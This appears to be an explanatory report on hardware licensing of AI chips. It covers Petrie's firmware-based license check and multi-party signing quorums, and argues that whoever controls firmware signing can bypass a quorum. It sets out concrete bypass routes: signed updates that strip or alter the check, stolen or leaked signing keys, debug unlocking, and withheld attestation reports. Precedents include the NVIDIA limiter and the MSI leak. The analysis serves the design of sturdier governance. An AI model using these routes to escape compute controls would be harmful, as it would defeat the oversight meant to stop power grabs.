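# Firmware signing by chip makers and multi-party control of AI chip licenses

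## How chip licenses and signed firmware updates work

A chip license is a signed digital message that lets one particular chip do a stated amount of work. Several researchers have proposed that AI chips, the specialized processors used to train and run large AI models, should stop working without a valid license. In some versions, a license is valid only when several independent parties have signed it, so that no single government, company or person can switch on a large amount of computing power.

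The license check could be part of the chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs on small processors inside the chip and controls how it starts and operates. Chip makers issue new firmware throughout a product's life to fix faults and add functions, and they sign each version so that chips accept it as genuine. If the firmware enforces the licenses, what a chip will do depends on both the signatures on its licenses and the signature on its firmware.

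A chip license is unrelated to an export license, which is a government's permission to ship goods abroad (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). The two are easy to confuse because export control was one of the first uses researchers had in mind for chip licenses. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. A smuggled chip that needed a new license every week or two would soon be useless to its new owner. Two reports from January 2024, one led by Onni Aarne and the other by Gabriel Kulp, outlined this idea, called offline licensing. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, then worked out a minimal version that manufacturers might deliver as a firmware update, even to chips already sold.

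The whole design depends on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key produced the signature for that exact message, and the check fails if the message has been altered. A valid signature does not show that the signer was careful or was free to refuse to sign.

### One license, from request to halt

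In Petrie's design, the chip's owner reads the chip's device ID and sends it to a regulator, by email in the simplest case. If the regulator approves, it writes a small file containing the device ID, a license number and a work allowance, and signs the file with its private key. The chip maker can pass the file on through its existing servers. The chip needs no live connection to the regulator, so the method suits data centers that keep their machines off the internet.

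Petrie measures work in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor, and gives an example license for 10^15 of them. NVIDIA (2024), the leading maker of AI chips, lists a top clock speed of 1,785 million cycles per second for its H100 NVL. At that speed the example license lasts:

10^15 ÷ (1.785 × 10^9 per second) ≈ 560,000 seconds, or about six and a half days.

At the chip's base speed it lasts nearly eleven days.

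When the chip starts, and again whenever its allowance runs out, the firmware looks for a stored license and applies four tests:

1. The device ID in the license must match the chip's own. Otherwise an owner could copy one license onto thousands of chips.
2. The license number must be higher than any number the chip has used before, which stops an owner from using the same license twice.
3. The allowance must be a reasonable quantity (a negative number, for example, fails).
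4. The signature must fit the message and the regulator's public key, which Petrie stores inside the firmware.

If no license passes, the chip reports an error and does not compute. If one does, the chip records the license number, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally while the meter counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for the next license.

Clock cycles are a convenient measure because every AI chip can already count them. They show how long a chip has run but not what task it performed, so a regulator who licenses a week of work cannot control how the owner uses it. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities that a meter could track, including arithmetic operations, memory transfers and energy. They also allow for a chip that slows down instead of stopping. In the scheme that Kulp and colleagues described for the RAND Corporation, an unlicensed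 chip falls back to 1% of its performance, according to Ansari's (2026) survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

The second test is harder to implement than it looks. The chip has to store the last license number in memory that its owner cannot rewrite, because an owner who could restore an old copy of that memory could reuse one license forever. Petrie suggests using spare eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow but never restore, and guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them free. If a chip had 100 to spare and each license used one, each license would have to last about 18 days to cover five years of operation. A regulator who wanted to cut the owner off might have to wait that long for the current license to expire. As a fallback, Petrie proposes that the chip generate a new request containing random data each time it starts, which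 the regulator signs and returns. The chip would then not need to store old license numbers, but the system would be more complicated and every boot would require an exchange with the regulator.

An owner who hoards unused licenses can also keep a chip running after the regulator stops issuing new licenses. Petrie therefore proposes that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before they grant more.

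### Why several parties would sign

Anyone who obtained the regulator's private key could produce licenses that every chip would accept. Petrie therefore raises the possibility of requiring signatures from several regulators, or from some fraction of an approved group, such as two thirds. The general form of this rule is an m-of-n license quorum, in which a license is valid only if at least m of n named parties sign it.

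Under a 5-of-7 quorum, a thief needs five private keys to forge a license. Any three parties can block a legitimate license by refusing to sign, because only four signers remain. In an m-of-n quorum, blocking a license takes n − m + 1 refusals, so raising m makes licenses harder to forge but easier to block.

A quorum also guards against a rightful keyholder who abuses the key for political ends. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, observes that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI systems that surpass top human experts could replace those people. Forethought is particularly concerned that a few company executives or senior officials might reserve the most capable systems for themselves, on grounds of security or productivity, and direct millions of copies to work on weapons design, hacking and political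 strategy. One remedy it proposes is to share access to advanced AI among multiple independent stakeholders.

Running millions of copies of an AI model takes many chips. If those chips needed licenses from several independent parties, someone trying to seize power with them would have to persuade several of those parties, or steal their keys, to keep the chips running. Ansari compares this principle to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons and finds it in several proposals. One would require all the designated parties to sign before a training run could start. Another would make a chip's operating license depend on approval from all, or a majority, of a defined set of governments.

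Licensing with a single signer could worsen the concentration of power, because the signer could turn off everyone else's computers. Ansari expects many states to reject a remote off-switch controlled by one party for this reason. A quorum of signers reduces that danger if its members are independent, which five agencies under one president mostly are not.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power, but lists technically enforced terms of service among those that no one can remove alone. Whether one person could remove a license quorum depends on who can change the code that enforces it.

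### One firmware update, from build to attestation

Engineers write a firmware update as source code, and a build system compiles it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the chip will run. The chip maker signs the binary with its private key. Firmware-signing authority is the power to make a chip accept new firmware as genuine, either by holding the key or by commanding those who hold it. This includes the power to make the chip accept firmware with the license check removed.

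Delivery is the least sensitive step, since altering the update in transit makes its signature invalid. Data center staff can install an update through the server's main processor or "out of band", through a separate management controller that stays reachable when the rest of the machine is off. NVIDIA lists secure out-of-band updating as a function of the H100 NVL.

When the chip next starts, it uses secure boot, a procedure in which it runs only firmware whose signature matches a key it already trusts. The chain of checks starts from the root of trust, which is unchangeable code, circuitry or a stored key that the later checks rely on. According to NVIDIA's product brief, the H100 NVL card carries a small security chip, the CEC, that authenticates the main chip's firmware before letting it boot. Petrie relied on this passage of the brief and quoted it accurately.

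The later *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) gives a consistent account, covering Hopper, the H100's generation, and its successor, Blackwell. It describes a root of trust inside the GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of processor NVIDIA sells for AI) and a secure boot that admits only firmware signed by NVIDIA. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset.

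Secure boot alone doesn't stop an owner from reinstalling old firmware, because its signature remains valid. If the license check arrived in version 10, an owner could avoid it by going back to version 9. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only rise and makes the chip refuse firmware older than a set version. Someone has to raise the counter, and Petrie would have factories do so on new chips and would ask owners to do so on chips already in use. The counter must also be raised after every flawed release, because the flawed version stays usable on any chip whose counter still permits it, even after the maker has published a repair.

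NVIDIA mentions rollback protection in its H100 brief, and the company's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* gives an example. For customers who use its security features, NVIDIA does not support downgrading from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. The wording does not make clear whether a hardware counter enforces this limit.

A regulator can use remote attestation to check whether the owner has installed the update. The chip produces a signed report stating which firmware it is running. It signs with its own private key, and the manufacturer keeps a record of the matching public key. Petrie would add the rollback counter's value to the report, to show that the owner can no longer return to unlicensed firmware. Attestation only identifies the firmware, so someone still has to examine the code to learn how it behaves.

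During a shortage of the CEC part, NVIDIA sold versions of the A100 and other cards from the older Ampere generation without it. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, those cards kept secure boot and rollback protection but lost firmware attestation and the ability to revoke signing keys. Such a card could in principle have enforced a license, but a remote regulator could not have used firmware attestation to confirm that it did.

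Petrie concluded that the H100 has the three features his minimal design needs: firmware verification, rollback protection, and memory that an attacker cannot easily modify. NVIDIA documents the first two. Petrie infers the protected memory from the rollback protection, which needs it to store a counter, but he leaves open how much of that memory is free to record licenses.

NVIDIA built its confidential computing mode, which uses these features, to protect a customer's data from whoever operates the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur place sophisticated physical attacks outside its scope. A license check, however, has to withstand the chip's owner, who has the hardware on the premises and perhaps years to work on it. Petrie accepts that the firmware design is open to physical attack but argues that such attacks would be expensive and hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. This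 argument is reasonable if the attacker is a smuggling ring, but weaker if it is a government.

### What exists in late 2026

No AI chip on the market is known to enforce a license that several independent parties must sign. Ansari wrote in April 2026 of multi-party approval for training runs that "No prototype exists" and rated the idea speculative, the lowest of four levels of readiness. The open problems include how to manage the keys, how to choose the signers, and what to do if one does not respond. Hardware-enforced licensing in general is rated one level higher, as technically plausible but without working prototypes. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six.

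The most similar commercial product was Intel On Demand, which charged customers to unlock functions already present in a server processor. Intel offered it on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable chips, with either one-time activation or metered pay-per-use. The mechanism was similar to Petrie's. According to the Linux kernel (2022) documentation, the processor's hardware used a previously installed key certificate to validate each activation license. Intel also gave each processor an inventory number, metered the use of paid features, and supported attestation of the meter's records. But Intel and its hardware partners ran the service to sell features, so a customer who did not pay still had a working processor, whereas Petrie's chip would stop working.

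O'Gara and colleagues cited On Demand as proof that companies had already deployed chip licensing, and Ansari repeated RAND's description of it as commercially viable. But TechSpot reported that Intel archived the project's public code repository on 10 November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reported that Intel had removed most of the project's documents from its website. The newer Xeon 6 line does not have the feature. Customers had objected to paying extra for circuits they had already bought. On Demand still shows that a mass-market processor can check licenses and meter use, but it also suggests that buyers will not accept such licensing.

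NVIDIA has turned to monitoring instead. Customers of its Fleet Intelligence service, which NVIDIA presented in 2025 as optional, install a software agent on their servers that sends data on the condition and use of their chips to a cloud service. The cloud service also uses attestation to check the chips' integrity. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it will require the tool for neocloud providers outside the United States, the newer companies that mostly rent GPU capacity to AI developers. These providers must use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the system judges location partly from communication delays, which give a rough measure of distance because no signal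 travels faster than light.

The service covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, roughly the number that O'Gara and colleagues gave in 2025 as an example of how many one leading developer uses to train its models. It cannot stop any of them. NVIDIA described the software as strictly observational when it introduced the service, so, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, the company could learn of smuggled GPUs in China and still be unable to switch them off.

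## How a signed update can cancel the license quorum

In Petrie's design, the regulator's public key sits inside the firmware, and the chip maker's signature covers the whole firmware file. If an owner substitutes a different key, the signature becomes invalid and the chip refuses to start. Petrie relies on this to stop owners from tampering with the key, but the maker can insert a different key, sign the new file and have every chip accept it.

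Petrie briefly discusses key theft. He suggests that several regulators sign each license, in case the regulator's private key is stolen. He notes that the maker's firmware-signing key needs protection too, because anyone who held it could make modified firmware look legitimate. An attacker might steal that key, or might get an employee of the chip maker to put a backdoor into the firmware. Petrie does not suggest requiring several signers for firmware.

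Petrie would let chip makers distribute licenses but not approve them, because they might grant licenses too freely to avoid the bad publicity of refusing customers. But a maker that signs the firmware can sign an update that makes approval unnecessary.

### The argument in steps

The argument that a signed update can cancel the quorum has four premises:

1. The license check is code in the chip's firmware, so a chip whose firmware lacks the check works without a license.
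2. The chip accepts any firmware that has a valid signature and a version number its rollback counter allows.
3. New firmware can alter the license check and all the data that the check uses.
4. The parties who sign licenses have no say over which firmware the maker signs.

Whoever holds firmware-signing authority can therefore run the chip without a signature from any license signer, if the chip's operator helps. Adding members to the quorum does not prevent this.

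The second premise describes secure boot working as intended, but the others depend on design choices. Engineers could build part of the check into hardware, which would weaken the first and third premises, or give the license signers a vote on firmware, which would remove the fourth.

A hostile update could delete the license check, but subtler changes would also work. If the attacker replaced the trusted license keys with its own, or lowered the number of required signatures from five to one, the chip would go on requesting and checking licenses as before. A meter that counted too slowly would let one genuine license last for years. If the firmware ignored the record of used licenses, the owner could load the same license every week. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, quote a description saying that one small processor inside NVIDIA's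 GPUs has access to everything in the chip, including the memory controllers. Firmware on such a processor could plausibly make any of these changes.

An update might also change who can approve later updates. Petrie and Aarne describe an update process for a guarantee processor, a separate, auditable processor that would check usage rules and could block work. In their process, an update can change both the list of approving parties and how many must agree, which is useful when, for example, a party leaves. But an attacker who controlled the process once could use the same feature to become the only approver, and the honest parties could no longer repair the chip with their own update. Stealing license keys gives thieves less lasting control, because the maker can retire those keys with new firmware, provided that owners install it.

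Some proposals for chip licenses pay little attention to firmware updates. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a scheme in which the people affected by an AI agent contribute units of a special currency for or against letting it run. The formula rewards breadth of support, so five supporters who contribute 4 units each outweigh one opponent who contributes 36. The outcome determines how much computing a signed license allows, and the paper calls the decision "self-enforcing" because the hardware requires that license. But if the license check is firmware, anyone with firmware-signing authority could override the decision by signing an update that removes the check.

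*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists forged licenses as a key enforcement risk and separately warns that highly resourced attackers might tamper with firmware. Attackers with genuinely signed firmware don't need to forge a license or defeat secure boot.

Arbitrum One is a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Moving money out of an account there normally requires a signature made with the account holder's private key. In April 2026, a group with the authority to change the network's code used that authority to bypass this requirement. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reports that an address linked to a $292 million theft held 30,766 ether, Ethereum's currency.

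Arbitrum's Security Council can upgrade the network's code in an emergency. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that, in a single operation, the council added a function that could impersonate the sender of a transaction, used it to move the money from the thief's address to a frozen one without the thief's private key, and restored the original code. One commenter on the announcement, who said the council needs nine of its twelve members to agree, approved of the rescue but pointed out that the council could use the same power to impersonate anyone.

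### The easier rule sets the security

The argument can be put more formally. Call any group that acts together a coalition, whether its members are willing or an attacker has captured them. Let L be the set of coalitions that include at least m of the n license signers, and let F be the set of coalitions that satisfy the firmware rule. If firmware can change the license check, and the chip's operator cooperates, the coalitions able to run the chip are those in

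L ∪ F,

meaning those in L, in F or in both. Write P(L) for the probability that an attacker captures enough license signers and P(F) for the probability that it captures enough firmware signers. The probability that the attacker can run the chip is then

P(L or F) = P(L) + P(F) − P(L and F),

which is never lower than the larger of P(L) and P(F). Adding license signers, or requiring more of them to sign, reduces P(L) but leaves P(F) unchanged.

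Suppose that an attacker captures each signer with probability 0.05, independently of the others. (The figure is only an illustration.) The probability of capturing at least m of n signers is the sum, for i from m to n, of

C(n, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(n − i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i signers from n. For a 5-of-7 license quorum this gives

21 × 0.05^5 × 0.95^2 + 7 × 0.05^6 × 0.95 + 0.05^7 ≈ 0.000006.

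| Rule | Probability of capture | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 7 license signers | 0.000006 | 166,000 |
| 1 firmware signer | 0.05 | 20 |
| 3 of 5 firmware signers | 0.00116 | 860 |

With a single firmware signer, the attacker's overall chance is 0.050006, about 8,300 times its chance of capturing the license quorum alone. Requiring more signers to approve a license would hardly reduce the overall chance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) mentions licenses that every government in a group must sign. If all seven signers had to agree, the chance of capturing all of them would be below one in a billion, but the overall chance would still be 0.05.

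Under a 3-of-5 firmware quorum, the chip accepts new firmware only if at least three of five named parties have signed it. The attacker's overall chance falls to about 0.00116, 43 times lower than with one firmware signer but still about 190 times higher than the figure for the license quorum.

### When the signers are not independent

These figures assume that capturing one signer makes it no easier to capture another. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2025) applied the same arithmetic to councils that can override the code of networks built on Ethereum. He calculated that if each member has a 10% chance of failing, there is a 0.27% chance that at least four of seven fail and about a 0.002% chance that at least six of eight fail. He warned that real members are not independent, since they "could collude, or all get coerced or hacked the same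 way".

A shared government is an obvious common cause of failure. Suppose there is a 2% chance that one country's government compels every firmware signer within its reach to sign. Otherwise, each of the five signers still has an independent 5% chance of capture. The probability that an attacker gains three of the five signatures then depends on how many of the signers that government can compel:

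| Firmware signers the government can compel | Probability of capturing 3 of 5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 0.0014 |
| 2 | 0.0040 |
| 3 or more | 0.021 |

A government that has power over two of the five signers still needs a third, and there is about a 14% chance that at least one of the other three is already captured. If it has power over three, it needs no one else, and the overall probability is about five times higher. Moving the fourth and fifth signers to the same country doesn't raise the probability further.

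The license quorum could have the same problem. If five of its seven members answered to that government, the probability of capturing it would rise more than 3,000-fold, from 0.000006 to about 0.02. A quorum drawn from several agencies, companies and laboratories in one country may therefore look much safer than it is.

Buterin considers a council better protected if it has eight members, six of whom must agree, and at least three come from outside the organization that runs the network. The organization then has at most five members on the council, too few to act alone. The equivalent rule for a 3-of-5 firmware quorum would be that no government may have power over more than two signers. Buterin considers such a rule helpful but "still far from perfect", because people in different organizations can also collude or use the same vulnerable software.

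Attackers may also have time to compromise the signers one by one. NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a draft report from the US standards agency on splitting keys among several holders, distinguishes common, independent and sequential compromise. If an attacker has a 5% chance of obtaining a given key in any one year and keeps every key it obtains, then after five years it has a 23% chance of holding that key and an 8% chance of holding at least three of the five. If the signers replaced their keys every year, making the old ones useless, the chance that the attacker would hold at least three valid keys at once during those five years would be about 0.6%. NIST describes a similar practice in which the holders periodically replace their shares of a key without changing the key itself.

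It also cautions that sharing a key gives attackers more places to attack, so whether it improves security depends on the kind of attack. This matters for AI hardware because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, several manufacturers supply the components on a single AI accelerator board, and each may run its own firmware. If firmware from any one of three suppliers could disable the license check, and each supplier had one signer with a 5% chance of capture, the attacker's chance of disabling the check would be 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. Whether a network or memory component could disable the check would depend on the chip's design.

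### What the attacker needs besides a signature

Someone who steals the maker's firmware-signing key but has no AI chips gains little from it directly, because the key provides no computing power. The attacker must control the chips or have an ally who does. A group that already owns a large data center and lacks only the licenses benefits most.

Someone also has to install the update. In the simplest arrangement that Petrie and Aarne describe, the approving parties publish signed updates and operators install them if and when they choose, so an operator can keep hostile firmware off its chips by not installing it. But if a company's own executives want to escape the quorum, they will want the update installed, and because updates can be installed remotely, they may need only a few administrators to help.

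The rollback counter is a minor obstacle, because the signer can give a new release a number high enough to pass. If the counter still allows a faulty official release, an attacker doesn't need to steal a key or corrupt a signer, because the maker has already signed that release by mistake.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that each license specify a minimum firmware version. An owner who refused to install new restrictions could then not use new licenses. This helps an honest authority spread its updates, but it does not keep out a hostile version with a higher number. If the update also replaces the code that compares version numbers, an attacker can remove the comparison.

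Finally, an update can cancel the quorum only if it can change the license check. Designers could prevent this by fixing the check permanently in hardware, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), manufacturers typically cannot repair hardware vulnerabilities in finished chips, whereas they can repair some firmware vulnerabilities. Correcting a faulty security feature could therefore mean replacing millions of expensive AI chips. Such faults are a real danger, since individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the hardware security of leading companies.

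New hardware is also slow to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would displace older chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work on them. A firmware check avoids that wait. In Petrie's plan, a later update could also add finer controls over what owners do with their chips. All these advantages depend on being able to change the firmware, and the attacker exploits that same ability.

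### What attestation would reveal, and when

Remote attestation could expose a hostile update, because a regulator can compare the firmware version in a chip's report with a list of approved versions. If the attackers had prepared a private version for their own data center, the regulator would see that it was not on the list.

The regulator would find the change harder to detect if the maker hid it in a release for all its customers. The report would then show an official version, and somebody would have to find the change in the code. Petrie and Aarne expect firmware to be harder for auditors to verify on a proprietary AI chip than on a dedicated guarantee processor.

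The reports also depend on the maker, which keeps the record of the chips' public keys in Petrie's design. An attacker who controlled the maker could add false keys to that record. Regulators who relied on it would then accept reports that did not come from genuine chips.

An operator can also stop sending reports, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Missing reports are suspicious, but perhaps not at first. If the regulator sees a report only when the owner requests a new license, it won't notice a missing one until the current license should have run out. That would be about a week for Petrie's example license on an H100 at top speed, or three months for the renewal period that Petrie and Aarne use as an example.

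By the time the regulator notices, its usual sanction, refusing to issue another license, no longer works because the chip doesn't need one. Someone would have to act outside the licensing system, for instance by sending inspectors, obtaining a court order or cutting off the data center's electricity.

Aarne and Petrie assume that retaliation can deter detectable attacks, and they propose a chip registry so that governments can identify the owner responsible for a violation. This deterrence could work well against a company that wants to stay in business or a state that fears its rivals. It is less convincing against people trying to take control of their own government, because they may be replacing the officials who would have to retaliate, or may already command them. Such a group might also need the chips for only a few weeks.

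A group could remove the evidence from the chips afterward. Arbitrum's council restored the original code during its emergency operation, but the blockchain kept a public record of every step. An attestation report, by contrast, describes only the firmware that a chip is running at the time. If the attackers later installed an approved version with a high enough number, the next report could look normal. A sharp rise in the rollback counter might reveal the attack if the report included the counter, as Petrie recommends.

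### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The nearest precedent for a chip maker's signed code removing a restriction on its own chips comes from the market for gaming cards. Cryptocurrency miners earn new coins by running enormous numbers of calculations called hashes, and GPUs are good at this. In February 2021, NVIDIA announced that it would limit mining on its new RTX 3060 card so that more cards would reach gamers (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). NVIDIA's driver, the software through which a computer operates the card, would detect signs of Ethereum mining and reduce the hash rate by around 50%. The company also launched a separate line of processors for professional miners.

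According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, NVIDIA spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter. Petrie later compared his own design to the limiter, and thought that a license check would probably be easier to build because the chip would not have to recognize particular kinds of work.

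The limiter failed less than three weeks after the card went on sale. NVIDIA released a development driver, version 470.05, to software developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing program. Two technology sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, found that the card could mine at full speed with this driver. NVIDIA then withdrew the driver and admitted that it "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter in some configurations.

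Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the RTX 3060 checked signatures on drivers and firmware to stop people from bypassing its mining limiter, but the driver without the limiter came from NVIDIA and had a valid signature. The driver had no expiry date, and too many people had copies for NVIDIA to recall it, so Smith expected miners on Windows to be able to use it indefinitely. At the time, an unrestricted card could earn about $5 a day.

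The damage was partial because the faulty driver did not run on Linux, which large mining operations preferred, and some of its other mining checks still worked, including one on the width of the card's connection to the computer. NVIDIA later restored the limiter with driver 466.27, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. The repaired driver had a lower version number than the faulty one, which came from a newer development branch. A rollback counter that compared only those numbers would have kept accepting the faulty driver.

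A year later, extortionists tried to make NVIDIA remove the limiter on purpose. In late February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ said it had broken into the company's network. According to PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter*, the group claimed to have had access to NVIDIA's servers for a week and to have gained administrator rights. It also said it took more than a terabyte of data, including schematics, driver and firmware source code, and employees' credentials.

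Lapsus$ first demanded a firmware update from NVIDIA instead of the usual money. The update was to remove the limiter from every card in the RTX 30 series, as HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak* reported. In return, Lapsus$ offered to "forget about" a large folder of stolen hardware files. On 1 March, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022), the group also demanded that NVIDIA make the current and future drivers for all its cards open source.

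The first demand shows that a chip maker's cooperation can be useful to an attacker. The extortionists already had the source code, but they wanted NVIDIA to distribute the change because an official update would reach ordinary owners and their cards would accept it. An attacker who wanted to remove a license check could pressure a chip maker in a similar way, and could threaten something more damaging than the release of trade secrets.

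But the mining limit differed from a license quorum in several ways. NVIDIA imposed the limit alone and was entitled to remove it alone, so the episode does not show a chip maker overriding other parties who had a right to refuse. The 2021 failure was an accident in a driver on the host computer, whereas Petrie's license check would run in firmware on the chip. The restricted cards were also scattered among consumers, and no regulator was asking for attestation reports. A regulator of data center chips could at least ask large operators to prove that they had stopped using a faulty version, and could withhold new licenses until they did. These measures would have some effect on owners who still wanted to comply, but none on an owner whose chips had stopped checking licenses.

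Lapsus$ also claimed it could bypass the limiter without NVIDIA's involvement. It offered to sell a bypass tool for $1 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hacker Seeks $1 Million for LHR Ethereum Bypass*, and Digital Trends reported that the tool apparently worked without changing a card's firmware. Sims, in *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm*, wrote that the group might be bluffing. If the tool was real, anyone could have exploited a weakness in the limiter without new firmware from NVIDIA, and a firmware quorum would not have prevented it.

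## How signing keys are held, stolen and bypassed

An attacker who wants chips to accept firmware that has no license check can insert the change into the chip maker's release process, or steal the signing key and sign the firmware elsewhere. The attacker may not need to do either if the chip's signature check has a fault, or if the maker once signed a flawed program that chips still accept. The documented cases below come from a maker of cryptocurrency wallets and from ordinary computers and servers, which check their firmware in much the same way as AI chips.

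### From source code to signed release

Companies differ in how they sign firmware, but the work usually goes through these stages:

1. Engineers write the source code in a shared repository. Any of them could add a harmful change, and so could an outsider with a stolen password. Suppliers could too, because several companies often contribute to one firmware image. According to Binarly's *PKfail* (2024), a report by a firmware security company, each contributor's security depends on the others'.
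2. A build server compiles the code into a binary. Its administrators could alter the binary without touching the source, and colleagues who read the source would find nothing wrong.
3. Other engineers review the changes and test the build. They could approve a bad change by mistake, for money or under orders. If an attacker had lowered the number of signatures a license needs from five to one, tests that tried only valid licenses would still pass.
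4. A release engineer, or a script, sends a signing request. This typically contains a hash of the binary (a short digest computed from the whole file) and names the key to use. Anyone with the right credentials could request a signature on a file that nobody had reviewed.
5. A hardware security module signs the hash. This is a tamper-resistant device that stores a private key and signs on request without revealing the key. Its administrators decide whose requests it accepts.
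6. The company releases the signed file. Staff could publish the wrong one, as NVIDIA did with its mining driver in 2021, or quietly give a special version to one customer.

The module stops people from copying the key, but it can't check what the code does. It signs a hash of the firmware, which doesn't reveal whether the firmware contains a license check. The module can verify the requester's credentials, log the request and, on some models, require several operators to log in. These controls apply only to the requesters, so the module will sign harmful firmware if the request is properly authorized.

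A company may also sign something risky because it is useful. GIGABYTE, a motherboard maker, signed a tool with options that let users bypass UEFI Secure Boot, the PC industry's version of secure boot. In a statement published in Sarvepalli (2026), the company promised to remove the tool from its update package.

A hardware security module still limits what an intruder can take. An intruder who copies a key from an ordinary file can sign firmware elsewhere for years without the company knowing. If the key is in a module, the intruder must send requests through the company's systems, which may record them, and loses access when the company closes the breach. This limit helps less against an attack on the license quorum, because the attacker needs only one signed file. That file works on every chip of that model, and closing the breach does not invalidate its signature.

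A chip maker counts as one signer, but many of its employees may be able to bring about a signature. Suppose that 50 people could each do so alone, and that each has a 0.2% chance per year of helping an attacker or losing their credentials to one. (The figures are only an illustration, and assume that the 50 chances are independent.) The chance that the attacker gains at least one of them in a year is:

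1 − 0.998^50 ≈ 9.5%.

If every signature needed two of the 50, the chance would be:

1 − 0.998^50 − 50 × 0.002 × 0.998^49 ≈ 0.46%.

A two-person rule inside the company therefore cuts the risk to about a twentieth. It protects against a rogue employee or a thief with one stolen password, but does little against management, who can give both employees the same instruction.

### One board, many keys

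An AI accelerator board can carry firmware from several suppliers for its GPU and its security, memory, network and power components, so different companies may hold the signing keys. The important keys for the license quorum are those that sign any image that can change or disable the license check.

Intel and PC manufacturers divide control of the signing keys for Intel's Boot Guard, which verifies a PC's firmware before the machine runs it. Matrosov and Pagani (2025) describe the process in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*. The processor first runs a small module that Intel has signed. This module checks a file called the key manifest, which the manufacturer has signed with its own key. The manifest authenticates a second manufacturer key, which signs the boot policy, and the boot policy contains a hash of the first block of the manufacturer's firmware.

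Companies also hold keys for related purposes, and news reports of "stolen signing keys" do not always distinguish them:

| Key | What checks it | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware-signing key | The chip, at start-up | Make the chip run firmware without the license check |
| Driver-signing key | Usually the host computer's operating system | Load a hostile driver, which defeats the license check only if the check relies on the driver |
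| Debug-unlock key | The chip's debugging circuits | Observe and control the processor while it runs |
| Device-authentication or attestation key | The maker or regulator, from outside | Make a counterfeit or altered device look genuine |

Chips contain debugging circuits that engineers use to find faults, and makers normally lock these circuits before sale. Intel's system has a "green" state that keeps them locked, an "orange" state that opens the parts belonging to the device maker, and a "red" state that opens everything to Intel. *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (Binarly, 2023) examines a leaked key that could authorize the orange state. The same key could also sign the boot policy and the firmware for power management and sensors. Binarly found it on devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller makers, and judged it more powerful than the leaked Boot Guard keys. The key may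 have been left over from development, in which case finished products should refuse it.

On an AI chip, someone with a key that unlocks debugging might be able to change the result of a license check while approved firmware was running. An attestation report would still list the approved version, and nothing in it would point to tampering unless it also recorded whether debugging was open.

### What leaked, and who trusted it

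In 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message broke into MSI, a maker of computers and motherboards. Matrosov and Pagani report that the group stole 1.5 terabytes of source code, databases and private keys. In the published data, Binarly found firmware-signing keys for 57 products and Boot Guard keys for 166. Anyone with a product's Boot Guard keys could alter its firmware and sign it so that the machine would accept it as genuine. Binarly compared the firmware on MSI's website with earlier releases and concluded that the intruders had not planted malicious code there.

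MSI cannot revoke the Boot Guard keys on machines it has already sold, because a manufacturer burns a hash of its root public key into fuses in the chipset when it builds a machine, and nobody can change the fuses afterward. Matrosov and Pagani said this is why current devices were still vulnerable to leaks from years earlier.

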